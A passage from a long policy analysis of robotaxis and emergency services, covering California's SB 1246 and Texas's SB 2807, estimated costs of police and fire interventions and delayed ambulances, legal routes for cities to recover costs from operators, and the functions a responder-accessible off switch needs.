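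The foundation's other main complaint was that the bill set arbitrary numbers instead of measuring performance. Besides the 10-minute limit, the foundation objected to a rule requiring one remote worker for every three vehicles. By May, Cortese had loosened the ratio to one for every five, and the legislature then removed it. The committee cited research by Bogg and Birrell suggesting that a person can effectively supervise five to seven automated vehicles, and that people watching only three tend to interfere too much.

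That research undermines the original ratio, but it doesn't show that Waymo's one assistant for every 43 vehicles is too few. Bogg and Birrell studied people who watch vehicles continuously, while Waymo's assistants respond to requests for help from the cars. The foundation was right that a better rule would be based on the number of requests and how long each takes to get a response.

The foundation's remaining objection, that vehicle design is a federal responsibility, could end up in court. The committee agreed in its analysis that federal law generally prevents states from setting vehicle safety standards that conflict with federal ones. Legislators removed a provision that would have had the highway patrol approve manual override systems, but kept the rule that remote staff must be able to release, move or switch off a vehicle without manual controls.

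Duties to answer a phone or send a tow truck look fairly safe from such a challenge, because they regulate how a company behaves on California's roads. A duty to equip the vehicle with a particular function is more vulnerable. Zoox is the obvious test case. Its two-year federal exemption should expire around the end of July 2028, about a month after California's rule begins. If NHTSA renews the exemption without requiring a remote release for the parking brake, Zoox could argue that California cannot require one. The state would probably reply that it is regulating traffic, which SB 1246's findings describe as a "traditional state police power".

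### What Texas requires

Texas requires much less of operators. Since 28 May 2026, companies running automated vehicles commercially have needed authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The rules come from SB 2807, which the legislature passed in 2025. Applicants must have insurance and file a first responder interaction plan with the Department of Public Safety. Each vehicle must have a recording device and be able to obey traffic laws.

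The department's published requirements don't include a deadline for answering a responder's call or sending someone to a stuck car. An operator has to file a plan that tells crews how to deal with its vehicles, but the plan could meet the requirement even if crews were left waiting on hold.

Authorisation is free and does not expire, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. This saves operators paperwork, but Texas therefore has no renewal process in which to review how a company has treated emergency crews.

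The state can act against an authorised operator only when a vehicle is driving in a way that could result in serious bodily injury. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) explains that this includes a substantial risk of death and injuries that cause lasting impairment. Blocking an ambulance might qualify even if the patient came to no harm, because the test is whether serious injury could result. A car that stalls in a bus lane almost certainly would not qualify, and most of the 248 incidents in Austin's log probably would not either, however much police time they took.

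State and local police still enforce traffic law, so an Austin officer has some power over a car that breaks it. The officer can also check the department's website to see whether a vehicle's operator is authorised, and can file a complaint if the car seems dangerous.

Texas could tighten some of its requirements without passing another law. SB 2807 allows both the Public Safety Commission and the motor vehicle department's board to make rules, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill. The two bodies might be able to require better response plans or set a time limit for answering calls. Lowering the serious-injury threshold would probably take a new law.

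## What an intervention costs

Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, wrote after the San Francisco blackout that there was no easy way to calculate the cost of the roadside help police and firefighters had given Waymo. But cities publish hourly rates for their crews, which are good enough for a rough estimate.

### Pricing one intervention

The cost of an intervention has five parts:

- the time of everyone at the scene, at the full cost of employing them
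- the use of their vehicles and equipment
- the dispatcher's time
- towing, if the city pays for it
- the expected harm to other people whose emergencies have to wait

Employing someone costs much more than their pay once pensions, insurance and overheads are included. The last part of an intervention's cost is the chance that it delays the response to another emergency, multiplied by the length of the delay and the harm done per minute.

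Sierra Madre, a small city near Los Angeles, charges $926 an hour for an engine with four staffed positions, according to the city's *Fire Fees* for 2025–26. The rate appears to cover both the crew and the engine. The city charges $191 an hour for a fire watch, and FEMA (2025), the federal disaster agency, lists a large fire engine at $162.44 an hour. Four people and one engine at those rates come to almost exactly $926. FEMA's rates exclude the operator's labour, so anyone using them has to add wages.

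Other cities charge less. Burleson, Texas, near Fort Worth, charges $554 an hour for an engine. Albany, in the San Francisco Bay Area, lists $100 an hour for an engine and $100 for each firefighter-paramedic in its *Fire Fiscal Year 25-26* schedule, so an engine with a crew of four would come to $500.

California cities have a reason to keep fees close to costs, though the two aren't always the same. The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Fee Certification FY 2025-26* (2025) explains that a charge for a government service can count as a tax, which needs voters' approval, if it exceeds the service's reasonable cost.

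These rates measure the crew time an intervention uses, but the city would pay that crew anyway. If a robotaxi holds up an engine for half an hour on a quiet afternoon, the fire department's spending barely changes. On a busy afternoon, the main harm is the delay for whoever needs that engine next.

### An officer for three minutes

Suppose a police officer already at the scene spends three minutes moving a car, about as long as Waymo said the first blockage in Austin lasted. The City of South San Francisco's *Master Fee Schedule FY 2025-26* sets an officer's rate at $175 an hour, so three minutes cost $8.75. A patrol car adds 91 cents at FEMA's rate. The city charges $102 an hour for police staff who are not sworn officers, a fair stand-in for a dispatcher, so three minutes of a dispatcher's time would cost $5.10.

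Moving the car costs about $15 in total. If the officer then spends 20 minutes writing a report, that adds $58.

### An engine crew for 30 minutes

At Sierra Madre's rate, half an hour of a four-person engine crew costs $463. Ten minutes of a dispatcher's time brings the total to $480. At Burleson's or Albany's rates, it would be a little under $300.

Towing can add to the cost. FEMA lists a flatbed tow truck at $103.29 an hour, not including the driver. Waymo arranges towing for its own cars, so the city would normally pay only if it used its own truck or hired one and wasn't reimbursed.

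### An ambulance four minutes late

Sierra Madre charges $345 an hour for an ambulance on standby, so a four-minute delay costs $23 at that rate. But if the ambulance is on its way to someone whose heart has stopped, the patient may die because of the delay.

*Predicting Survival From Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Larsen, Eisenberg and colleagues, 1993) estimated how quickly the chance of survival falls with delay, using records from King County, Washington, of patients whose hearts were in a rhythm that an electric shock can correct. In the model, a patient who got every treatment at the moment of collapse would have a 67% chance of survival. That chance falls by 2.3 percentage points for each minute before CPR starts, 1.1 for each minute before a shock, and 2.1 for each minute before advanced care such as drugs.

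The harm therefore depends on who is already with the patient. If nobody has started CPR, a four-minute delay to all three treatments lowers the chance of survival by 22 percentage points. If a bystander is doing CPR but has no defibrillator, the drop is about 13 points. If firefighters have already given CPR and a shock, the modeled drop is about eight points, but that may be too high. *Advanced Cardiac Life Support in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 2004), a large Canadian study, found that adding advanced care to a system with rapid defibrillation did not improve survival.

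Comparing the harm from these delays with staff time requires putting a dollar value on it. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024. At that value, the worst of these delays causes about $3 million of expected harm, and the mildest may cause almost none.

Most patients start with worse odds than those in the model, because most cardiac arrests don't involve a shockable rhythm. Only about one in ten Americans survives a cardiac arrest outside hospital, so an average patient's chance of survival cannot fall by 22 percentage points. A loss of one percentage point per minute is a more reasonable average. That is $137,000 a minute, or about $550,000 for four minutes.

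A crew stuck behind a robotaxi is usually responding to something less urgent than a cardiac arrest. If one emergency call in 100 is a cardiac arrest and delay does no harm in the other 99, the average harm is still $1,370 per minute of delay. Assuming no harm in the other 99 calls understates the average, because delay also matters for strokes, severe bleeding and fires.

The same figure can be used to estimate the cost of emergencies an engine might miss. Suppose an engine that normally gets ten calls a day is held for 30 minutes, and the next-nearest engine takes two minutes longer to arrive. The chance of a call during that half-hour is about one in five, so the expected harm is about $550.

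| Case | Staff and equipment | Expected harm from delay |
|---|---|---|
| An officer takes three minutes to move a car that holds up one ambulance for a minute | $15 | $1,400 |
| An engine crew is tied up for 30 minutes | $480 | $550 |
| An ambulance is four minutes late to a cardiac arrest | $23 | About $550,000, but possibly almost nothing or as much as $3 million |

Staff time costs less than the delay in all three cases, though only slightly less for the engine. It is also much easier to estimate. Doubling an hourly rate adds only a small amount, but changing one assumption about who reached the patient first can change the estimated cost of a delay by millions of dollars. A city that bills only for staff time would charge $23 for the most harmful case in the table.

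### Passengers who don't wake up

Many calls about robotaxis involve a car that has stopped where it should, with a passenger inside who doesn't respond. Austin's police and firefighters call these cases "sleepers". Only about 3% of them end with a trip to hospital, according to ambulance commander Roger Patterson, cited in a Bloomberg article carried by Transport Topics. That would be about three of the 99 cases in Waymo's first nine months in the city. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such calls in 2025.

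A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger, but a remote assistant can only talk through the speakers and look through the cabin cameras. Company rules often require a 911 call if the passenger doesn't answer. On camera, a sleeping passenger can look much like one in cardiac arrest, so Austin's dispatchers assume the worst when the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing.

By this calculation, dispatchers are right to send crews without waiting for more information. Sending one engine and one ambulance for half an hour costs about $640 at Sierra Madre's rates, plus about $550 for the risk to anyone else who needs the engine. If a four-minute wait would do $550,000 of harm to a passenger in cardiac arrest, sending crews at once is worthwhile as long as more than about one passenger in 460 is in cardiac arrest. Roughly one in 33 goes to hospital, though Patterson did not say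 how many of those had heart trouble.

On the same assumptions, Austin's 99 checks cost about $63,000 in crew time, or $21,000 for each person who went to hospital. Patterson told the council the calls were "very resource-heavy" and that the service did not want to commit so many people to them.

Sending crews quickly also helps less if the company is slow to call. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute ride in Los Angeles and woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after the trip had ended. A Waymo assistant had tried repeatedly to wake him before calling 911. If he had been in cardiac arrest, the firefighters would almost certainly have arrived too late.

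The most useful improvement would be a sensor that detects breathing. Carmakers already use radar to find children left in back seats, and a similar device would let the assistant detect whether a passenger is breathing, which it can't do with the camera. Dispatchers could then send one crew if the passenger was breathing normally and a full response if not.

### Training and meetings

A city has to prepare for robotaxis even if they rarely get in the way. If 1,000 police officers each spend half an hour on Waymo's online course, their time costs $87,500 at South San Francisco's rate. A four-hour session with real vehicles would cost $700,000 for the same officers. The $87,500 would cover more than 5,800 of the three-minute interventions.

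The expected benefit would still exceed the cost of the online course if the training got one ambulance to a cardiac arrest a minute sooner. But a department in an area with few robotaxis should probably train its dispatchers and a few officers first.

Planning takes up the time of more senior staff. The agenda for the City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026) listed a police lieutenant, a fire battalion chief, an ambulance commander and a transport official from the city's Autonomous Vehicle Safety Working Group to brief councillors on incidents with autonomous vehicles.

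Austin's fire department charges $148 an hour for construction meetings, according to the City of Austin's *FY26 Approved Fee Schedule*. At that rate per person, a hypothetical two-hour monthly meeting of six officials would cost about $21,000 a year. That is a modest amount of meeting time for a city with several operators.

### Who pays now

By default, the city pays for the crews, and people whose calls are delayed bear the harm. Council Member Paige Ellis said contacting Waymo's remote staff during an emergency was a poor use of police and ambulance time, the Austin Chronicle reported. Austin pays for that time whether or not Waymo's car caused the problem.

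Fees cover only part of the cost of emergency care. In the 2025 financial year, San Francisco's fire department expected to spend $149 million on ambulance services and collect $55 million in fees, or 36.6% of the cost. The city also has a vehicle incident fee of $249 or $598. This fee appears to be based on an ordinance from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2010), which concerns vehicle contents left on the street and would not clearly cover a stalled robotaxi.

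A sleeping passenger may even get a bill. San Francisco charges $568 when its crews treat someone without taking them to hospital. According to KTVU's *This Bay Area city just passed a $427 'first responder fee'*, deputy fire chief Mark Corso said the department bills for assessments but waives the charge for very minor care. A passenger whom a Waymo employee can't wake might therefore be charged if paramedics examine them, but should pay nothing if they wake up and walk away.

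Since January 2026, San José has billed insurers $427 each time its firefighters provide paramedic-level care, according to the City of San José's *San José First Responder Fee Launches 1/1/2026* (2025). The fee moves some of the cost from the city to the patient's insurer but none to the operator of the autonomous system.

### Whether this is a subsidy

Smith, who teaches law at the University of South Carolina, argued in his post about the blackout that emergency crews in Austin and San Francisco are "effectively subsidizing" the companies as they develop and run driverless cars. The post appeared on the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

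A company that runs driverless cars saves the drivers' wages but sometimes still needs a person to move a car or wake a passenger. When a police officer or firefighter does this for free, the public subsidises the operation by supplying a little of the labour the company has cut.

The subsidy for development is less direct. The company learns what to fix from each failure on a public street, and the people stuck behind the car lose time in the process. After the blackout, for example, Waymo changed how its cars handle dark traffic signals. The city benefited from that change too, but Waymo can use it everywhere it operates.

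The cost of staff time alone makes it hard to support Smith's later statement to Bloomberg that local governments were "massively subsidizing" the industry. Austin had 99 sleeper calls over roughly the first 10.7 million miles Waymo drove there, or about nine per million miles, which would cost $5,900 in crew time. Obstructions plausibly occur 0.4 to five times per million miles and, at $480 each, would add between $190 and $2,400 per million miles. The total is less than one cent per mile, before training and meetings.

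Delays could make the subsidy much larger, especially when a whole fleet fails. A 40-minute ambulance delay, like the one during the blackout, could do more harm than years of sleeper calls.

Smith argued that a company loses much of its incentive to act when someone else is there to take responsibility. His argument holds whatever the size of the bill. If a 911 call costs Waymo nothing and a technician costs it money, Waymo has a financial reason to rely on the police even when a technician would be better for everyone else. Waymo has other reasons to fix the problem, because blocking ambulances threatens its permits and reputation.

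### What fewer crashes would save

Cities also pay for human drivers' mistakes. Police direct traffic around broken-down cars, firefighters cut people out of wrecks, and cities don't normally bill taxi companies when an officer attends a crash. Counting every public cost of robotaxis but not the crashes they avoid would make them look worse than they are.

The number of crashes reported to police is the best measure for this purpose. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2024), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars were in 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 4.68 for human drivers. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates were 0.6 and 2.8.

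The paper is peer-reviewed but not independent, because the researchers worked for Waymo. In a larger 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, much the same team found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The larger paper supports the general result, but the earlier one is more useful here because it counts the crashes that police recorded.

At the same hourly rates as before, avoiding 2.6 police-reported crashes and 2.2 injury crashes would save about $2,700 per million miles. This assumes that each police-reported crash takes two hours of an officer's time, and that each injury crash also needs a fire engine for half an hour and an ambulance for an hour.

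| Effect on crew time | Dollars per million miles |
|---|---|
| Checking on sleeping passengers | $5,900 cost |
| Dealing with obstructions | $190 to $2,400 cost |
| Attending fewer crashes | $2,700 saving |

The crew time saved through fewer crashes would offset the time spent on obstructions but not the time spent on sleeping passengers. Waymo's cars therefore probably take up more crew time than they save in a city like Austin. If Waymo could resolve half the calls about sleeping passengers without 911, the time used and the time saved would be much closer.

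Counting the injuries themselves reverses the result. Avoiding 2.2 injury crashes per million miles is worth $44,000, even at a deliberately low value of $20,000 per crash. If there were five obstructions per million miles and every one delayed an ambulance by four minutes, the expected harm would be about $27,000, but many obstructions delay nobody. Unless fleetwide failures are common, the cars probably do much more good by avoiding crashes than harm by causing obstructions.

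This comparison leaves out several things that could change the balance. A robotaxi drives empty between passengers, so a trip may involve more miles than it would in a private car, and some riders would otherwise have taken a bus. On the other hand, some of the sleeping passengers were probably drunk, and a city would much rather wake them in a robotaxi than have them drive. The estimate also omits how often police help human drivers whose cars have broken down, and counting that help would reduce the extra burden attributed to robotaxis.

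The savings also go to different people from those who bear the costs. People who avoid a crash benefit, as do their insurers, but the fire department still has to staff the engine that a robotaxi blocks. A city can reasonably welcome the safer cars and still want their operator to pay for the crews' time.

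## Making the operator pay

A city usually cannot bill an operator for its crews' time unless a law allows it. In much of the United States, courts will not make a company reimburse a government for ordinary police, fire or ambulance work, even if the company's carelessness made the work necessary. Lawyers call this the free public services doctrine, or the municipal cost recovery rule when the government is a city.

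### The derailment at Flagstaff

The leading case began on 31 March 1981, when four railway tank cars carrying liquefied petroleum gas derailed near Flagstaff, Arizona. The fire department evacuated people up to a mile away. The city spent $41,954.81 on overtime, equipment, medical staff and food for the evacuees, and sued the railway for the money. The city lost in both the trial court and the federal appeals court.

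Kennedy (1983) gave the appeals court's reasons in *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Ry. Co*. Companies and their insurers expect to compensate people the companies injure, but not to reimburse the fire department. Taxes already spread the cost of emergencies across the public, which Kennedy considered "neither irrational nor unfair". The railway may have been better placed than the city to prevent the accident, but he thought legislators should decide who pays, as a matter of fiscal policy. They would notice the problem without a court's help, because the state and its cities "feel the pinch when they pay the bill".

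That last argument doesn't fit California's robotaxis well. Cities pay for most of the crews, but the state makes most of the rules, so cities have little power over the costs they bear. The argument about expectations is also weaker for a young industry, which can still build the cost into its fares as it expands.

The court was predicting how Arizona's own judges would rule, so other states did not have to follow its decision, but many have. A California appeals court applied the same rule in 1986, when San Luis Obispo County tried to recover the cost of policing protests at a nuclear plant. *State v. Black Hills Power, Inc* (Davis, 2015) adopted it for Wyoming after a utility's power line allegedly started a wildfire that cost the state about $5.2 million to fight. Wyoming already had a statute making railways pay to put out fires they caused, which the Wyoming court took as a sign that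 legislators expected taxes to cover other fires.

Legal scholars have criticized the rule. Lytton (2002), in *Should Government Be Allowed to Recover the Costs of Public Services from Tortfeasors?*, argued for abolishing it as unfair and inefficient. In practice, legislatures have weakened it through individual statutes.

### When a government can recover its costs

Besides cases where a statute allows recovery, Kennedy recognised exceptions for removing a public nuisance and for protecting the government's own property. The nuisance exception may help cities, because California's definition of a nuisance includes unlawfully obstructing a street. However, the cases Kennedy cited involved polluted water and abandoned bridge piers, and he distinguished them from normal police and fire work. A city would therefore have a better chance of recovering the cost of removing a robotaxi abandoned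 for days than the cost of ten minutes of an engine crew's time.

The property exception let Wyoming seek the cost of protecting state land from the fire, but it would rarely apply to a stalled car. When a Waymo backed over a fire hose in Austin, the city could presumably have claimed for any damage to the hose, but not for the firefighters' wages.

Several California statutes allow recovery of emergency response costs. Under section 53150 of the Government Code, a drunk driver whose negligence causes an incident must pay for the emergency response, including the crews' wages, up to $12,000 per incident. Section 13009 of the Health and Safety Code makes people who negligently start a fire, or let one escape, pay the cost of fighting it. The state's Supreme Court held in 2021 that a company can be liable when its employee starts the fire. Many other states make people pay for fighting a fire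 even if they were not negligent, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

None of these laws covers a robotaxi that is merely in the way. An operator whose negligence caused one of its cars to start a grass fire could owe the full cost of putting it out, but the fire department could not use the same law to bill the operator for a car that only blocked fire engines on their way there.

A city can still ask the operator to pay. A fire chief quoted in FindLaw's *Police and Fire Costs* found that most companies willingly paid for responses to hazardous spills. An operator waiting for a permit might also pay a modest invoice, but a city could not count on it.

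### Ways to charge

An itemised bill charges the operator for the time and equipment a crew used. For a short intervention, preparing the bill can cost more than the work. An officer's three minutes moving a car cost about $15, but half an hour of a civilian employee's time to write the invoice would cost $51 at South San Francisco's rate. Half an hour of an engine crew's time costs about $480, so it is worth billing for.

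Itemised bills also leave out the harm to people who have to wait for help. Guttel and Porat argue in *Tort Liability and the Risk of Discriminatory Government* that a careless party should pay for this harm as well as the crew's costs. When an ambulance is late to a cardiac arrest, this harm can be thousands of times the cost of the crew's time.

Guttel and Porat also warn that a government that can recover its costs will give better service to people who can pay, for example by posting more fire engines in a rich neighbourhood than in a poor one. The risk is smaller with robotaxis, because a dispatcher gains nothing personally from sending a crew to a billable call. But a city short of money might settle for selling roadside help instead of pressing operators to need less of it. Guttel and Porat prefer charges set in advance, because a city then earns nothing extra by sending a crew.

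With a flat fee, a service doesn't have to work out the cost of each call. Many American cities charge for false burglar alarms after a few free ones each year, and some British fire services charge building owners for repeated non-emergency rescues from lifts. Owners don't pay for an occasional fault, but the fee gives them a reason to maintain their equipment.

Freeing people from a stuck lift is much like dealing with a stalled robotaxi. Usually nobody is hurt, and the owner could pay an engineer to come, but has less reason to if firefighters will do the job for free.

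For robotaxis, the number of free incidents should grow with mileage. Otherwise, a large fleet would use up its allowance in weeks, while a small one might never reach it. Suppose a fleet drives 20.8 million miles a year, Waymo's pace in Austin in the first half of 2026, and interferes with emergency work five times per million miles, the upper estimate for that city. It would cause 104 incidents a year. With one free incident per million miles and a $500 fee for each additional one, the operator would pay about $41,500 a year. That would roughly cover the crews' time but would hardly change a large company's plans.

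A fine can be higher than the crew's costs, so it can also reflect the harm caused by the delay. But the city has to prove that the operator broke a rule, and there may be no violation if a car is trapped behind police tape.

Permit fees are a good way to cover costs that a city has to pay no matter how well the cars perform, such as training and planning meetings. San Francisco issues permits for trying out novel mobility devices, and it can already raise the administration fee if running the scheme costs its transport agency more than expected. California issues robotaxi permits at the state level, so the state would have to collect a similar fee from operators and share it with cities.

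A charge per trip or mile is easy to collect because operators already count both. A bill introduced in Washington, DC, in May 2026 would tax commercial operators 15 cents a mile, according to LegiPlex's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026). That is about 18 times the highest estimate of the per-mile cost of crew time spent on Waymo's sleeping passengers and obstructions. The money would go to public transport and to taxi and rideshare workers, so the tax is mostly for purposes other than recovering that cost. An operator would also pay the same rate whether or not its cars blocked ambulances. A city could instead charge a higher rate to operators whose cars cause more obstructions.

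Finally, the state can make the operator do the work itself. At San Francisco's hearing on the blackout in March, city officials and Waymo agreed that first responders were having to remove too many disabled cars, SFCTA reported. Having to send a technician to every stalled car gives the operator a reason to prevent stalls. Technicians seldom arrive in the first few minutes, though, and someone has to check that they come at all.

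| Instrument | Operator's incentive to improve | Work for the city | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised bill | Weak, because it leaves out harm from delay | High, especially for short interventions | The operator pays for the help it used |
| Flat fee after a free allowance | Moderate for repeated failures | Low, once the city has defined an incident | Forgives bad luck, but may not match the cost of a particular call |
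| Fine | Strong if it is large and likely | High, because the city must prove a violation | Only operators that break a rule pay |
| Permit fee | Almost none | Low | Careful and careless operators pay alike |
| Charge per trip or mile | Almost none at a fixed rate | Low | Larger fleets pay more, however well they behave |
| Duty to send technicians | Strong if the state or city enforces it | Moderate, because someone must check response times | The operator deals with its own cars |

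Requiring operators to send technicians is the best starting point, because it reduces the crews' work rather than compensating the city afterwards. Operators could pay a flat fee for the cases that crews still handle, and fines for long or repeated obstructions.

### SB 1246's penalties

From July 2028, California courts will be able to impose penalties of up to $5,000 for each violation of the section of SB 1246 that covers the duties to dispatch technicians and to warn cities about fleetwide failures. The text on GovBuddy also allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle for obstructing or interfering with an emergency or police operation, but only if the problem lasts more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

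Suppose a robotaxi blocks a street at a fire scene for 45 minutes. The officers there try the remote assistant first and request a technician at minute 20. Only the 25 minutes after that request count, so the city cannot seek the obstruction penalty. If the officers had made the request at minute 10, 35 minutes would have counted and the operator could have owed up to $10,000.

The operator could still owe up to $5,000 in the original example. Its duty to dispatch a technician begins when it receives notice, which can be an electronic signal from the car. If the car signaled at minute two that it was stuck, and the operator sent nobody until the officers asked at minute 20, the city could sue over the 18-minute delay.

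A slow phone line could help an operator avoid the larger penalty. If a dispatcher spends ten minutes on hold, the 30-minute period probably starts only when someone answers and hears the request. The city cannot sue over the wait itself. A dispatcher should therefore ask for a technician early in the first call and write down the time, because waiting to see whether the remote assistant succeeds gives the operator extra time.

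The operator also benefits when a public crew moves the car for it. If firefighters push the car aside 29 minutes after the request, the city has paid for their labour and the operator owes no obstruction penalty. The Austin ambulance blockage would have been far too short to trigger the penalty. The larger penalty is therefore useful against long obstructions, but it does nothing about a four-minute delay that could kill a patient.

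The March version of the bill was much tougher. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), it set a $10,000 penalty for interfering with an emergency, with no 30-minute grace period. It also penalized blocking ordinary traffic, at $1,000 after five minutes if the car could still drive and $5,000 after 30 minutes. Three violations of the bill would have been grounds for restricting or suspending a permit.

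Under that version, the city in the example could have sought $10,000 no matter when the officers asked for a technician. But operators could also have faced penalties for delays they couldn't practically prevent. They told the committee that some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits. Thirty minutes is a reasonable time to allow a technician in a city, but much too long for an ambulance to wait.

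### Why a city must go to court

Cortese and the bill's sponsor wanted cities to enforce the penalties much like traffic tickets. The committee's staff warned that the text did not clearly allow this and that a court would probably have to impose the penalties. Under the final law, a city can obtain them only by suing. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is misleading on this point because it describes the fines and then adds that cities "can also take legal action", as if suing were a separate option.

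Suing over a single violation may not be worth it. If a city lawyer costs $200 an hour and a simple case takes 40 hours, the city would spend $8,000 to pursue a penalty of at most $5,000. It would do better to sue over 20 violations at once, which would also help show repeated failures. But the operator might then not face a penalty until long after the first failure.

Even if the city proves its case, the court can award less than the maximum or nothing. A judge might reasonably excuse an operator whose technician left at once but was delayed by a freeway closure.

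The penalties are not reimbursement either. A city that spent $480 on an engine crew could receive $10,000, while a city that spent far more during a blackout could receive nothing if it could not prove a violation. The money goes to the city or county that sues, not to a patient whose ambulance was late, and that city or county may not have done the work. A state highway patrol officer moved the Waymo car on Interstate 280, but under SB 1246 only a local government could have collected a penalty.

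### San Francisco's proposed fee

In July 2026, San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan, a member of the city's legislature, proposed charging operators a "cost recovery fee" when a driverless vehicle "causes a false emergency report or impedes emergency response". ABC7 San Francisco reported that the city attorney was drafting the measure and that Chan's office hoped it would take effect before the end of the year.

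Chan was still working on the fee structure on 28 July, according to The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026). By early December, no news outlet appears to have reported that Chan had introduced the measure or that the Board of Supervisors had voted on it, so it seems to remain a proposal.

Chan called the proposed charge a fee, though headlines called it a fine. Under California's limit on fees, the charge could cover a crew's time but not the harm to a patient who had to wait.

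A fine could be larger, but the state's Vehicle Code generally bars cities from setting their own fines or fees for violations in areas it covers. The code already requires drivers to make way for emergency vehicles, so an operator could challenge a local fine or fee for failing to do so. SB 1246 preserves cities' "other enforcement authorities" but does not give them new ones. A fee for unnecessary emergency calls would probably be easier to defend, because the city would be charging for a service instead of punishing the way a car drove.

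Calls about sleeping passengers would also bring in most of the money, if the city counted them as false emergencies. Charging about $640 per call for an engine and an ambulance would have raised $160,000 from San Francisco's 250 such calls in 2025. Charging $480 for each of the fire department's 31 reports of obstructions, which may cover several years, would raise less than $15,000.

### Penalties compared with the cost of technicians

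SB 1246 is more likely to change operators' behaviour if obeying it costs less than paying the penalties. If a technician with a vehicle costs $50 an hour, keeping one on duty at all times would cost $438,000 a year.

Suppose a fleet the size of Waymo's in Austin operated under California's rules and caused 104 incidents a year. If the operator never sent anyone and the city won the full $5,000 every time, the penalties would come to $520,000, slightly more than the cost of one technician on duty around the clock. If the city won the full amount in only a quarter of the cases, the penalties would fall to $130,000. Stalled cars that blocked only ordinary traffic would add to the total, since the duty to dispatch covers them too.

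Hiring a tow truck only when a car gets stuck is much cheaper. At FEMA's rate for a flatbed, plus $50 an hour for the driver, a 90-minute job costs about $230. A one-in-four chance of a $5,000 penalty costs an operator $1,250 on average, so even one that cared only about money would send the truck.

The penalties are therefore likely to lead operators to sign contracts with tow firms, but probably not to keep technicians on standby in every district. Only the obstruction penalty gives the operator a financial reason to have a truck nearby, and it applies only when the car interferes with emergency or police work.

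Penalties give operators even less reason to prepare for a fleetwide failure. After the San Francisco blackout, people retrieved 63 Waymo cars. If Waymo had been charged both maximum penalties for each car, it would have owed $945,000, while keeping 30 crews on duty all year would cost about $13 million.

The risk of losing a permit is a stronger incentive. At an assumed $20 a ride, a one-day suspension in California would cost Waymo about $1 million in revenue, more than the maximum penalties for all 63 cars.

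### Whether charges would do harm

If an operator has to pay when it calls 911, its staff may wait too long before calling. This is a serious concern when a passenger is unresponsive, because the remote assistant may be the only person who knows that something is wrong. A $640 fee is trivial compared with a passenger's death, but it could still influence a company's rules on how long assistants keep trying to wake someone. Ditto Kasendar's nearly hour-long wait in Los Angeles shows that calls can come far too late even without a fee.

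A city could avoid most of this risk by charging nothing when the operator calls within a few minutes of a passenger failing to respond, or when the passenger goes to hospital. It could also recover the cost through a small charge per mile, which wouldn't depend on how often the operator called.

The concern is much weaker for blocked streets, because the responders are already there and can make the call themselves. But remote staff may try to talk an officer out of requesting a technician, since the request starts the 30 minutes.

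Operators could also object that charges would slow the spread of cars that crash less often than human drivers, but that depends on the size of the charge. Recovering the full cost of crew time would add less than one cent a mile, or about four cents to a five-mile ride. Even the $520,000 in penalties would add only about 12 cents. Few passengers would switch to a human driver over such amounts. Washington's proposed tax would add 75 cents to the same ride, and more if the operator also had to pay it on the empty miles between passengers.

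Keeping a technician on duty could cost a small company more per mile. If Waymo's 300 cars in Austin shared one technician on duty around the clock, the cost would be about two cents a mile. A company with 20 cars, each driving the same distance as Waymo's, would pay 32 cents a mile. It could reduce that cost by hiring a tow firm that also works for other companies.

To be fair to operators, a city should charge them only for jobs that a taxi driver would normally have done, such as moving a working car or waking a passenger. Billing them for ordinary crashes, especially ones that another driver caused, would treat them worse than taxi companies.

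## Designing an off switch for people outside the company

A penalty may persuade an operator to send a tow truck, but a firefighter beside the car needs something that works before the truck arrives. In the incidents so far, crews have needed at least five different things from what people tend to imagine as a single off switch, and a control that provides one of them can make another impossible.

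### What "off" has to include

A crew may need a vehicle to stop, stay stopped, release its controls, move as directed or power down.

In May 2026, a Waymo car carrying Elliot Slade entered a construction zone on Highway 101. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away," he said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Police followed the car but could not have used a button on its body, so an off switch has to work from a distance too.

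Release lets people at the scene take over and move a stuck car, which they could not do with a switch that only stops it. In September 2023, five Cruise cars got stuck at an Austin intersection that was closed for crowds leaving an amphitheatre. Fire officials phoned the company, took manual control and steered the cars out. "Not fast, but it worked," they reported, according to Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023).

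| Function | When a crew needs it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A car is heading for a fire hose or a work crew | It stops on rail tracks or in the only open lane |
| Stay stopped | Someone is under the car or working beside it | The car blocks the next ambulance |
| Release | The car has to leave and its software can't drive it | A thief drives it away, or it rolls downhill |
| Move as directed | Nobody is free to drive, or there is no steering wheel | The person giving directions can't see everything around the car |
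| Power down | There has been a fire or a crash | The crew loses the voice link and may no longer be able to free the wheels |

A vehicle needs all five functions. If a requirement joins them with "or", as California's does, a crew may not get the function it needs.

A stationary car should also show the crew whether it is waiting for a gap in traffic or cannot move until someone releases it. With one agreed light for "held", the crew could tell without a phone call.

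### What the Cruise car did after it stopped

The case for separating "stop" from "stay stopped" rests largely on what happened over about nine seconds in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs those seconds from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

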